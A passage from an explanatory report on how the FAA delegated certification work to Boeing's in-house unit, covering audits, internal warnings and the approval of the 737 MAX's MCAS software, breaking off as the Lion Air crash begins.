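Congress was also moving towards more delegation. In 2003 it required the FAA to develop certificates for design organizations, which would allow them to make their own approvals. Unlike the holder of a delegation, a certificate holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board if the FAA takes its certificate away. The FAA thought the ODA could serve as a model for these organizations. In February 2012, the FAA Modernization and Reform Act required the agency to review its certification process with industry and consider how to use delegation, including ODAs, more effectively.

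The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 went further. President Donald Trump signed it on 5 October, 24 days before the first 737 MAX crash. It added a section on ODAs to federal law (49 U.S.C. 44736). Until then, the law had said that the FAA "may" delegate, and the 2005 rule let the agency delegate whatever functions it considered appropriate.

The new section, in the original wording given in LegalFix's *Organization designation authorizations*, used "shall" to oblige the FAA to require a procedures manual and then "delegate fully to the ODA holder each of the functions" specified in it. The agency could limit a function only if, once the delegation was in force, it inspected or investigated and concluded that safety and the public interest required the limit. It then had to work with the company towards restoring full authority.

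Suppose a company's manual authorized its unit to approve stress calculations for brackets. Before the Act, an FAA engineer who was uneasy about a new alloy could persuade the agency to keep that finding without showing that the company had done anything wrong. Under the Act, the FAA first had to delegate the finding, then inspect or investigate, and then conclude that safety required a limit. Neither unease about the alloy nor wanting to learn about it was enough on its own to keep the work.

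The agency still had some control, because it approved the manual, could refuse to include a function, and could end a delegation at any time. But a manual describes kinds of work a company may do for years, often before anyone knows what the next aircraft will need. And ending the whole authorization is a drastic response to doubts about a single finding, especially for an agency that depends on the company's designees.

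Manufacturers had made the main argument for the change in their comments on the 2005 rule. They saw little sense in the FAA checking the same things again one by one after it had examined a company, approved its procedures and accepted its staff. Supporters of the rule expected delegation to lighten the agency's workload and help it meet demand. By the same reasoning, delegating a function on paper but keeping it in practice wastes effort, because the company pays for a unit and still waits for the agency, while FAA engineers spend time on routine work. Requiring the FAA to give a reason for keeping a function also protects companies from officials who hold on to work out of habit. FAA offices had a history of differing in how they treated designees.

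This is a good argument against arbitrary decisions, but it assumes that the FAA can tell when a company's work is getting worse. Unions and other critics had already objected to expanding delegation in 2005, when the agency could still take back a finding at its own discretion. The 2018 wording made their concern more serious, because the FAA needed evidence before it could limit a function, and it got some of that evidence by doing some of the work itself. An engineer who has never reviewed a calculation for the new alloy may not know what to look for in an inspection. The Act also did not distinguish between familiar technology, for which full delegation is easiest to defend, and a system new to both the company and the agency.

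The FAA certified the 737 MAX under the 2005 rule, 19 months before the Act, so the Act could not have contributed to the approval. By the time of the first crash, however, Congress had acted on the view that the FAA delegated too little. Congress struck out the instruction to "delegate fully" in 2020, according to the legislative notes reproduced by CustomsMobile.

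## Boeing's delegated unit and the warnings about it, 2009 to 2016

The ODA programme fully replaced the older schemes in November 2009, and Boeing's engineering designees became members of a single unit inside the company. By the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, then known as authorized representatives. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing chose and managed them itself because it had long experience of delegated work.

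The unit's lead administrator was a vice president responsible for safety, security and compliance at Boeing Commercial Airplanes, the division that makes the company's airliners. A vice president had the rank to protect the unit from pressure, as the FAA had intended, but was also part of the management of a business that could not sell its aircraft without the unit's approvals.

The FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office (BASOO), near Seattle, supervised the unit. In October 2019 the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation authorities that the FAA set up after the crashes, counted 45 staff there, including 24 engineers and only 6 senior engineers. In 2020 the Department of Transportation's inspector general counted 42, including 23 engineers and 3 inspectors. Before the crashes, the inspector general's *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and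 Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015) had put the number of staff at about 40.

Boeing's 1,500 representatives outnumbered BASOO's 24 engineers by about 62 to one. GAO's 1993 figure of eleven to one is not strictly comparable, because it covered only people working on new airliner designs. The newer ratio also overstates the FAA's capacity for oversight in one respect, because BASOO's engineers also did the certification work that the agency had kept. The panel found two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes, some of them new engineers with little airworthiness experience, and doubted that 24 engineers were enough for both oversight and certification.

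### How a concern could stop short of the FAA

Under the old system, Boeing's designees had dealt regularly with an FAA engineer. Now Boeing managers and a group of advisors stood between them and the FAA's technical experts. The FAA had wanted something like this, partly because its experts were receiving so many questions from the designees. Having the company filter out trivial and duplicate questions saves a small government office a lot of time.

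The advisors and managers who screen out trivial doubts also decide which doubts are trivial. According to the international panel, Boeing's procedures let a representative contact BASOO directly only about technical matters, to better understand a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented. A representative who doubted a load in the calculation for a bracket would therefore take the question to an advisor or a manager. The manager might then ask the design team and be told that the load meets the rule as written. The representative could still refuse to sign, but someone who is unsure will often accept a ready answer from colleagues, and sometimes the colleagues will be right. If the representative accepts it, the FAA receives an approval with no record of the doubt.

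No rule required a representative to pass concerns to the FAA, so a concern could stay inside Boeing without anyone hiding it or breaking a rule. The House committee found several cases in the approval of the 737 MAX in which representatives knew of a problem or raised it inside Boeing and the FAA did not hear of it. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the old designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would have. He thought that check had gone. This is one person's recollection, and Boeing's designees had also depended on Boeing for their pay under the old system, but whom they talked to had certainly changed.

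The same arrangement made it harder to enforce Boeing's duty to prevent interference, because the people best placed to report a breach now spoke mostly to Boeing.

### Choosing representatives and removing them

Congressman Daniel Lipinski worried that ODA companies could choose the people who acted for the FAA with little or no oversight from the agency, and he asked the inspector general to investigate. In response, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General published *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011). Between August 2009 and May 2011, its auditors worked in five of the FAA's ten aircraft certification offices and visited Boeing, Cessna and Bombardier-Learjet. They interviewed FAA staff and unit members and examined the members' qualifications.

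The auditors found no conflict with the law, but they confirmed the main point of Lipinski's concern. Companies could normally appoint unit members without the FAA's agreement after two years, or sooner if they had shown they were capable. The FAA's offices disagreed about their remaining role. Only three of the five offices looked up candidates in the agency's database of past designees. Some managers thought these checks would continue after the first two years, but engineers in the field thought they would stop.

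At one manufacturer, which the auditors did not name, FAA engineers wanted the company to remove a unit member. He had found that a type of aircraft complied with the fuel system rules, and the engineers believed he had ignored wording that clearly showed it did not. The company disagreed. It suspended his authority only after nearly a year of discussion, and only temporarily, and in the meantime he kept approving data on the FAA's behalf. The company had also promoted a former designee to first-level manager in its unit, although the FAA had recorded a consistent lack of integrity in its evaluations of him and advised against ever giving him such authority. When the company asked the FAA whom to appoint to another key post, FAA managers approved the candidate FAA engineers had objected to most.

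Removing a poor designee had also been slow before the ODA. The House committee describes a case in which the FAA became concerned about an individual designee's work in 1997 but only refused to renew his appointment from January 2001.

The FAA meant to make up for its smaller role by concentrating on risky projects, and it had built a computer tool to identify them. The auditors found that the tool gave the same weight to the rule on the design of critical flight controls as to the rule requiring a no-smoking decal. It rated one project as low risk although the company was new and needed closer supervision. Engineers reported that a single assessment could take weeks or months. The FAA withdrew the tool in August 2009 and planned to bring it back in late 2011, so engineers had to rely on their own judgement in the meantime. The agency also intended to use the "applicant showing only" approach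 for low-risk projects, but engineers told the auditors they would never accept a project without reviewing the data.

It was too early to judge the ODA by its results, so the auditors looked at the FAA's audits, from 2005 to 2008, of companies that held the older delegations. They found 45 instances that suggested the agency had not carefully reviewed a certification plan in advance. In one, the manufacturer had no evidence that anyone had performed critical tests on a new engine component. These cases are not direct evidence about Boeing's new unit, but they are relevant because the FAA was going to supervise the ODA companies by much the same methods.

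The FAA accepted all or part of every recommendation. It permanently removed the unit member in the fuel-system dispute. It promised to review each company's appointments for a full two years, write a procedure for removals and improve the risk tool, with most of the policy changes due by September 2012. It called a database of all unit members impractical and offered to record only those whom companies had removed. The auditors objected that a poor performer might leave before being removed and so go unrecorded. They also asked for interim guidance at once, because the problems affected the core of the programme. They regarded the cut in individual designees as a good step toward efficiency and wanted better controls around it, but they did not ask the FAA to resume choosing unit members.

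### The complaint from inside the FAA

A concern that reached BASOO or its parent office could still go unaddressed there. While the auditors were finishing their work, FAA employees were complaining to the inspector general about their own managers, some by anonymous fax. A special investigator interviewed staff of the Transport Airplane Directorate, the FAA office near Seattle responsible for airliners, and sent a memo to the agency's audit chief on 22 June 2012. The memo became public through a records request. *Investigation Found FAA Employees Warned of Boeing Influence Over Safety Approvals* (Robison, 2019) described it nine days after the second 737 MAX crash, and a spokesman for the inspector general confirmed it was authentic.

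The investigator substantiated the central allegation, that managers in the directorate and at headquarters had "not always supported" their staff's efforts to hold Boeing to account. The employees' main example was that managers had overturned a recommendation to remove the administrator Boeing had chosen for its ODA unit. Staff also complained that managers had not dealt adequately with potential conflicts of interest, and many reported retaliation for speaking up.

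The finding matters because staff tried to use the FAA's power of removal against the administrator, the most senior person in the largest unit, and their own managers stopped them. Robison's account does not establish whether the staff were right about the administrator. Managers are entitled to overrule engineers, and the charge that the managers had "too close a relationship with Boeing officials" was the staff's interpretation.

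Robison mentions no correction that followed. The memo had gone to the agency it criticized, and Congress had little reason to take it up because it was then asking for more delegation. On 22 May, one month before the memo, a joint FAA-industry committee formed in response to the 2012 Act had recommended that the agency expand the ODA programme and use it fully. The manager of the Transport Airplane Directorate and a Boeing advisor on ODA projects co-chaired the committee. The FAA based its next round of reforms on the committee's report.

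### A new kind of battery

In January 2013, lithium batteries caught fire on two Boeing 787 Dreamliners, one of them a Japan Airlines plane that had just landed in Boston. The FAA grounded the 787, the first time it had grounded an aircraft model since 1979, and other countries did the same. The grounding lasted three and a half months. Boeing enclosed the battery in a box designed to contain any future fire.

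Robison reports that Boeing's designees had overseen the tests of the battery packs. In its November 2014 report on the Boston fire, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment of the battery system left out the most severe effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the gap. The board attributed the incident both to Boeing, which had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and to the FAA, which had not identified the deficiency when it certified the aircraft.

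The case is awkward for both supporters and critics of delegation. Supporters expected the ODA to free the FAA to look closely at new and critical technology, and a large lithium battery on an airliner was both. FAA staff did look at it, and they missed the problem. Critics can't simply say that the FAA should have kept the work, because it had kept at least a share of reviewing the company's assessment. The fires were clearer evidence of the FAA's lack of capacity, which GAO had described twenty years earlier. The House committee later wrote, similarly, that the ODA could not account for all of the 787's problems, but that weak FAA oversight had contributed to them.

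The grounding was a public warning to airlines, passengers and Congress, but the problem had a mechanical fix. The 787 was back in service by the end of April 2013, about nineteen months before the safety board explained how the certification had gone wrong.

### What FAA inspectors were looking at

In 2014 the inspector general's auditors began another audit of the ODA program, this time at the request of Congressman Peter DeFazio, who doubted that the FAA had the staff and tools to oversee it. DeFazio later chaired the House committee that investigated the 737 MAX. For their October 2015 report, the auditors picked five manufacturers at random from the 46 with an ODA and added an engine maker. Boeing Commercial Airplanes was one of the six, and the auditors also visited the six FAA offices that oversaw them.

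The audit's best-known figure is that the FAA oversaw only 4 percent of the people doing certification work on its behalf in fiscal year 2014. That figure covers only company personnel stationed at suppliers, the outside firms that make aircraft parts. The six companies had 411 such people, and FAA staff had reviewed 16, all from one company. That company had 257 people at suppliers, so its rate was about 6 percent. The FAA had reviewed no supplier-based personnel from the other five companies and none of the 101 people working abroad. One of the sites without a review was a supplier that built entire fuselages for one type of aircraft.

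The FAA also reviewed few of the people working at the companies' own sites. One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing personnel and reviewed 9 of them in the year, partly for lack of time and travel money. The inspector general's statistician thought a sound sample would have been almost 60. Of the 159 FAA engineers and inspectors on the six oversight teams, 70 had not met the minimum of inspecting one checklist item a year. Some teams had misread the requirement and thought one inspection for each technical specialty was enough, which suggests that the FAA's guidance was as much a problem as its workload.

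The ODA left the checking of individuals to the company, and the few checks the FAA did make were often poorly targeted. The auditors read 123 findings by FAA inspection teams at five companies, and about half were minor, such as paperwork errors. One company had used its marketing name on a technical document instead of its official name. Another had left informal notes in a project folder, and resolving this with the FAA took more than a year. Only one of the six offices used data to plan its inspections. Manufacturers also complained about the paperwork, and said they would prefer the FAA to be directly involved in projects with novel features.

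The FAA also had no reliable way of knowing how many people it needed, including at BASOO, the office that oversaw its biggest delegation. Its staffing model did not account for a company's size or the complexity of its projects, and it left out BASOO. An FAA manager said this was because Boeing was large and unique, and the agency wanted to improve the rest of the model first.

One finding deserved more than the partial paragraph it received in the audit report. Companies had to audit their own units and give the FAA the results, and four of the self-audits that the auditors reviewed recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure. A representative's complaint could therefore reach the government, even if only in summary, without passing through BASOO's contacts at the company. FAA teams were supposed to read the self-audits for trends, but some offices did so less thoroughly than others.

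The auditors made nine recommendations. The FAA agreed fully with six and partly with three, and promised the most important reform, a set of tools for directing oversight to the greatest risks, by 31 March 2017. It approved the 737 MAX on 8 March, about three weeks before that deadline. In its reply to the audit, the FAA wrote that the growth of the industry "requires that the Agency delegate an increasing number of oversight functions", and that without the ODA American aircraft production would face unacceptable delays. The audit did not contradict this. The auditors called delegation essential to the FAA's goals, and agreed with the industry and the agency that the solution was to oversee systems and risks more intelligently. On that view, poor oversight was a reason to improve the programme, and the FAA could keep expanding it before the improvements were in place.

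### The settlement and the survey

By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing. Most concerned known problems that Boeing had failed to fix or keep from recurring, and some concerned late reporting. The cases involved millions of wrongly shaped fasteners, tools left inside aircraft, cargo doors on the 777, the risk of fire in fuel tanks, and subcontractors who had falsified certification records. Boeing and the FAA settled all 13 in an agreement that took effect on 1 January 2016. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it broke the terms over the next five years.

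The House committee thought these sums insignificant for a company with more than $80 billion in gross profits over roughly the period of the violations. Most of the agreement dealt with manufacturing and a new company-wide safety management system, but one clause provided that the two most senior people in Boeing's ODA unit "will not advocate" for Boeing. According to the committee, the FAA's investigations had found that employees who were supposed to represent the agency were representing the company.

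That clause is odd because the 2005 rule already required Boeing to keep its unit members free of conflicting duties. The FAA had evidence that Boeing was not doing this for the people at the top of the unit, and it responded by getting the company to promise to comply. It could have limited or ended Boeing's authority, but BASOO's two dozen engineers could not have taken over the findings of 1,500 representatives, and Boeing was in the middle of certifying the 737 MAX. Threatening further penalties was more practical, but the FAA was slow to impose them. The Washington Post reported in June 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the agency had not imposed any of the additional $24 million in penalties.

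In November 2016, during the busiest period of the 737 MAX certification, Boeing reported internally on a survey of its authorized representatives. Of those who responded, 39 percent perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Elsewhere, the committee summarized the first result as 39 percent saying they "had experienced" undue pressure, which is a stronger claim.

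The figures describe only the people who answered. Representatives under pressure may have been keener to take part, which would make 39 percent too high. Others may have stayed silent because they feared the consequences, and the second figure suggests that such people existed. The survey also doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision. It is still the most direct evidence from the period, because it came from the representatives and Boeing had no reason to exaggerate the problem. It also shows a second obstacle to reporting concerns. Even if Boeing's procedures had let representatives call BASOO about anything, more than a quarter of those who answered would have thought about what might happen to them afterwards.

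Boeing's managers received the survey in a document with "next steps" in its title. Two of them, the 737 MAX's programme manager and its chief project engineer, told committee staff in 2020 that they had known of the results, but they dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant issue. The committee obtained the document from a whistleblower.

### The last objection before the approval

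The FAA was planning to reorganize its whole certification service along the lines the 2012 committee had proposed. In February 2017 three unions representing its engineers, inspectors and other staff sent a dissenting report to Dorenda Baker, the service's director. They wrote that BASOO concentrated on meeting Boeing's certification needs and gave few resources to oversight. They said the new plan would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent and rely more on audits after the company had made its findings.

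The unions argued that such audits were unlikely to find an unsafe feature, and that many aircraft might already be carrying passengers by the time the audits took place. They wrote that it "contradicts human nature" to assume a company would always judge its own designs correctly when a lot of money depended on the answer. The unions had an interest in keeping their members' work, and they offered no measurements of how many faults the existing reviews caught. They pointed out that the FAA had no data to support its changes either.

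The FAA certified the 737 MAX a month later and put the reorganization into effect in July.

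## How the 737 MAX and its flight control software were approved

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus, which in 2011 was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its single-aisle A320. Boeing believed it did not have time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the 737 Next Generation, the version it was then selling. A report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes in detail how the FAA came to approve the plane. The report is harsh on both Boeing and the agency, but its chapter on MCAS draws heavily on Boeing's own emails and engineering records.

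### A design from 1967 with new engines

Boeing built the first 737 low to the ground because passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews lifted luggage into the hold by hand. The engines of the 737 Next Generation cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with at least 28 inches on Boeing's 787. The MAX's larger engines would not fit in that space, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward on the wings, which changed how the aircraft behaved when its nose was high.

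Boeing applied for an amended type certificate rather than a new one. Under the federal rules on changed products, a company generally has to meet current standards for whatever it changes and whatever the change affects. It may keep older standards for the rest, and sometimes for a changed part if meeting the current ones would be impractical or add little to safety. The review therefore depends on someone recognizing the changes and their effects, and the company is the first to know about them. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, describes the inspector general's finding that the FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes and that Boeing did not identify MCAS as one.

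Boeing also wanted the MAX to be easy for existing 737 pilots to fly. The FAA grades the training that pilots need when they move between versions of an aircraft, from level A, which can mean reading a bulletin, to level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing set a design objective of no more than level B for the MAX, which pilots can complete with computer lessons and a test. In May 2013 Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, listed the programme's open risks for senior colleagues. One was that training would exceed 16 hours, and he named an autopilot change that MCAS had made necessary as a possible cause.

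The MAX kept the rudder cable design of its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation, despite having new engines. If an engine breaks apart, fragments can cut the cables and pipes that a pilot needs to control the aircraft. This happened in 1989 to a DC-10, which crash-landed in Iowa, killing 112 people. When the FAA accepted the cable arrangement on the Next Generation in 1997, it wrote that more thrust or new engines would require it to review its position. In 2016 FAA managers nevertheless offered Boeing a way to show that the MAX complied without changing the design.

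At least six FAA specialists refused to agree. A safety review board set up an expert panel, which concluded in January 2017 that the managers' method did not meet the minimum level of safety. The board supported the panel, but the manager with the final decision replied that the agency had followed its rules and procedures, and the FAA found the design compliant. The committee counted at least 18 FAA officials who had recommended otherwise, 13 of them technical experts. The FAA made this decision itself rather than leaving it to Boeing's designees, and it went against the advice of its own experts.

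### What MCAS did

The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too steep, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. On the MAX, adding thrust at a high angle of attack pushed the nose up further. The new engines also caused a problem in the wind-up turn, a tight, fast turn that companies must perform for certification. The FAA requires a smooth transition, but pilots felt the resistance slacken as they pulled back on the control column. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but they did not solve the problem, so it turned to software.

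MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and so correct how the control column felt in the pilot's hands. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the elevator, a hinged surface at the back of the stabilizer. They adjust the stabilizer itself to balance the aircraft, which they call trimming, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. If the stabilizer moves far enough, it can overpower the elevator, and pulling on the column will no longer raise the nose.

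The first version of the software acted only at higher speeds, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force, the load that builds up in a tight turn, were above set limits. Airline passengers would not normally experience such a turn. When the software did act, it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.

The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle of attack, one on each side of the nose. MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them, and did not compare their readings. If the sensor in use wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly unless the pilots knew how to stop it. These sensors are often damaged because they stick out of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. The committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s.

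Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker based on the Boeing 767. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, had limited power to push the nose down, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the column. To stop the system on the MAX, a pilot had to recognize the problem and carry out the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes cutting off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer.

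### The enlarged version

About a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX did not handle well near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to deal with this too, allowing it to act at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, more than four times as far as the original version. The low-speed version could not require high G-force before activating, because an aircraft that slows towards a stall does not build up the G-force of a tight turn. A false reading from a single sensor could now trigger a much larger movement soon after take-off, when the aircraft is slow and close to the ground.

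Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, approved the change at a meeting in Everett, Washington, on the morning of 30 March 2016. Teal later told committee staff that when he approved MCAS he had not known that it used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He oversaw the engineers' work on the programme, but they reported to the heads of their own specialties, so he depended on them to bring him important facts.

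In December 2015 a Boeing engineer who also acted for the FAA as an authorized representative asked colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. On 13 June 2016 a test pilot found that the enlarged MCAS was working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. The same engineer saw in the data that repeated MCAS activations were making the aircraft oscillate. He recommended entering the problem in Boeing's defect-tracking system, and one of the test pilots did so.

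Two days later, another engineer asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was wrong. When someone asked whether the repeated activations were a safety issue, the answer was that they probably weren't, although a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". At a meeting on 22 June, Boeing's engineers and pilots decided to raise the angle at which MCAS would activate, to make trimming easier. They saw no need to redesign it for a faulty sensor, reasoning that other systems would also react to the fault and the effect of MCAS would be small in comparison. They also decided no further flight tests were necessary.

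Boeing later said its experts had judged that crews could manage repeated activation with familiar techniques. Engineers have to dismiss many possible problems, and this group did discuss the one that mattered. But their reasoning stayed in an email, and in December 2018, after the first crash, Boeing told the FAA that the reasoning was missing from its formal certification documents. The representative who had asked about the sensor was not required to tell the agency, and no FAA engineer took part in the decision.

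### Four seconds and ten seconds

Boeing's engineers also had to rate the danger of MCAS activating when it should not. The FAA's most serious rating is catastrophic, for failures that it expects to kill several people aboard, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The next is hazardous. FAA guidance holds that the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have made it very hard to justify using only one sensor. The guidance the committee quotes covers small aeroplanes, but the same principle applies to airliners.

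In 2012, Boeing simulated a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn and timed how long two pilots took to respond. One pilot, working with another crew member, took about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and found the result catastrophic, because he could no longer stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. On 1 November, an engineer asked the test pilots whether training would make crews quick enough to justify a hazardous rating, or whether Boeing should "step up to catastrophic" because some pilots would be too slow.

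Boeing rated an unexpected activation of the software as "hazardous." It assumed that the activation would feel like any other runaway stabilizer, which pilots already train for, and that pilots would recognize and correct it within four seconds. The four-second assumption came from FAA guidance on runaway stabilizers. After the crashes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the international panel that reviewed the approval, found no studies to support the guidance and noted that pilots may take much longer in real accidents.

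The test showed that a professional test pilot could take ten seconds to respond, and that the consequences would then be fatal. It involved only two pilots in one unusual manoeuvre, so it can't show how often an airline crew would take that long. The conditions were also easier than in a real failure, when a faulty sensor triggers MCAS, sets off other warnings and can make the airspeed and altitude displays wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to all of these alerts at once.

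Between July 2015 and June 2018, Boeing recorded the slow reaction in six versions of an internal document on the requirements for MCAS. The wording barely changed, even after the company expanded MCAS. At least four authorized representatives prepared, reviewed, approved or received these documents. Boeing found no record of sharing any of them with the FAA, and Teal and Leverkuhn told the committee they had not known of the ten-second result.

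The rating also depended on training pilots to recognize the failure. Before the MAX entered service, though, the FAA agreed to Boeing's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing could argue that crews didn't need to know about MCAS to recognize a runaway stabilizer. But the Indonesian investigators of the first crash pointed out that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake it for the Speed Trim System, an older function that also moves the stabilizer automatically, but more slowly.

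### What Boeing told each part of the FAA

The confusion between MCAS and the older system began in May 2013, when a group of Boeing employees discussed whether to stop using the name MCAS. They wrote in a company database that "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost" because of changes to manuals, training and maintenance. They decided to use the name only inside Boeing and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the Speed Trim System. According to the minutes, emailed that June, emphasizing a new function might increase the "certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

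Boeing has disputed the charge that it concealed MCAS, telling the committee in a September 2020 letter that its employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to American and foreign regulators, by name and as new. The committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, sometimes calling it new, and that MCAS was technically part of the Speed Trim System. The dispute is therefore about emphasis and detail. The international panel found that Boeing's certification documents would not have told the FAA's technical staff which sensor MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer, so an engineer could know its name without knowing these details.

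The representative's part in the plan is harder to assess. The description was accurate, and a Boeing engineer would have had no reason to object to it. But the representative was acting for the FAA, and the plan's stated purpose was to avoid attracting FAA attention. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the inspector general found undue pressure on Boeing's representatives during these years, though none of the evidence related directly to the MAX.

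The FAA has separate offices for certification engineering, flight testing and pilot training, and Boeing communicated with each differently. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after Teal and Leverkuhn approved the enlarged MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, emailed the office that evaluates training. He asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual because it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That description fitted the original version better than the enlarged one. The FAA official, who did not know about the change, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it, a question that later mattered in a criminal case against him.

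The FAA's flight-test staff learned more about the changes than its certification engineers, who had to judge whether the design was safe. Boeing planned for its own pilots and the FAA's to try the enlarged version of the software in a simulator in June and in the air in July, and FAA staff observed it during flight tests. The inspector general found that Boeing had not told the certification engineers about the changes, according to Courthouse News. Boeing also did not submit certification documents describing them, according to AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

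These findings come from two reviews by the inspector general's office, a timeline of the approval published in June 2020 without recommendations (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020) and a full audit published in February 2021. In the timeline, investigators concluded that Boeing had not told the FAA "the scope and potential safety impacts" of the changes, as quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020). They also blamed poor communication inside the FAA. Its test pilots could have told its engineers that MCAS now worked at low speed, but apparently nobody made sure that they did.

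### The documents the FAA kept and then handed over

Two certification plans covered most of the MCAS paperwork, one for the elevator and stabilizer and the other for the autopilot and related systems. Each included a safety analysis, in which Boeing described what could go wrong with the system and how serious the result would be. Boeing proposed that the FAA delegate all the findings in the stabilizer plan. In April 2015 the FAA delegated several of the documents but kept the safety analysis for itself. It also kept the safety analysis in the autopilot plan.

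The FAA therefore still had authority to approve both documents when Boeing enlarged MCAS in March 2016, and when Boeing's engineers dismissed the problem of repeated activation in June. In November 2016 Boeing submitted a new version of the stabilizer analysis. The FAA accepted it in December and delegated its approval to Boeing's ODA unit. In January 2017 the agency rejected a version of the autopilot analysis because some of the information needed correcting. In the same response it delegated approval of the corrected version, so Boeing's representatives would decide whether Boeing had made the corrections. The FAA certified the aircraft in March.

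Delegating the last step is reasonable if only minor corrections remain and the agency's engineers already understand the system, but the FAA's engineers did not. The international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans, or an earlier safety assessment, to describe the low-speed version. Gates adds that the assessment Boeing sent to the FAA left out the company's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. After the first crash, the FAA's draft review concluded that an independent reader could not have understood the whole system from the safety assessment.

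The FAA first learned about MCAS as a small addition to an existing system that would act only in rare conditions, so it gave MCAS little attention. When Boeing changed MCAS, nobody at the agency who was responsible for the decision reconsidered how much attention it needed. This resembles the case of the bracket whose electrical unit doubled in weight after the FAA had decided how closely to look at it. An engineer who had read the safety analysis carefully might have asked which sensor MCAS used, but would have needed some reason to pick that question out of hundreds of others.

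When a design raises a difficult or unusual point, the FAA writes an issue paper describing it and how the company should address it. The agency wrote 88 of these for the MAX, including four on flight controls, but none specifically on MCAS. The international panel thought that if FAA technical staff had fully understood the system, they would probably have required an issue paper, which would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. The panel had the benefit of hindsight, but the tanker's design shows that Boeing, at least, had already thought about how to limit such a system.

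The Department of Transportation OIG's 2021 audit found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS.

### How much of the MAX Boeing approved

According to the inspector general, the FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans (32 percent) in 2013. By November 2016, before it approved the aircraft, the agency had delegated 79 of 91 plans (87 percent), and the number it kept had fallen from 59 to 12.

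The figures show a real change but not its cause. The FAA may have grown more confident in Boeing's work as the project went on, or it may have run out of staff as the deadline approached. Each plan also counts equally in the figures, whether it covers a routine item or the stabilizer.

The FAA could retain parts of a plan that it had otherwise delegated. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the 87 percent of plans that were delegated included the flight control and stabilizer plans, which contained MCAS. In November 2016, however, the FAA still retained the safety analyses in both plans, so the percentage understates how much the agency had kept at that point. It can also overstate the FAA's involvement, because the agency may not closely examine the documents it keeps. Retaining these two analyses did not lead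 it to understand MCAS.

The inspector general's figure of 94 percent for 2018 covers four manufacturers and counts activities rather than plans, and the FAA had already approved the first MAX by that year. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show how delegation changed, though both show manufacturers' employees doing most of the approval work. The FAA's internal estimate for the 747-400 was 95 percent, so the MAX was not unusual in this respect.

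By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, or about 87 percent. The two safety analyses it delegated later belonged to plans already counted. Many people have repeated the claim that Boeing certified 96 percent of the MAX. That figure is much closer to the one for 2018, and people may have applied a number for a year's work to a single aircraft. The word "certified" is also misleading, because the FAA issued the certificate.

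These percentages would not have drawn anyone's attention to MCAS. The FAA could have raised its share considerably by keeping ten more plans on other systems, and the software would have been the same. It was more important for the people judging the safety of MCAS to know how far it could move the stabilizer, what could trigger it, and how long a pilot had taken to stop it.

### The two crashes

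The first MAX entered passenger service in May 2017 with the Malaysian airline Malindo Air. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta for Pangkal Pinang, also in Indonesia. One of its angle-of-attack sensors was reading too high. The fault made the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and caused the airspeed and altitude displays to be wrong. When the crew retracted the flaps (the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed), MCAS began pushing the nose down.

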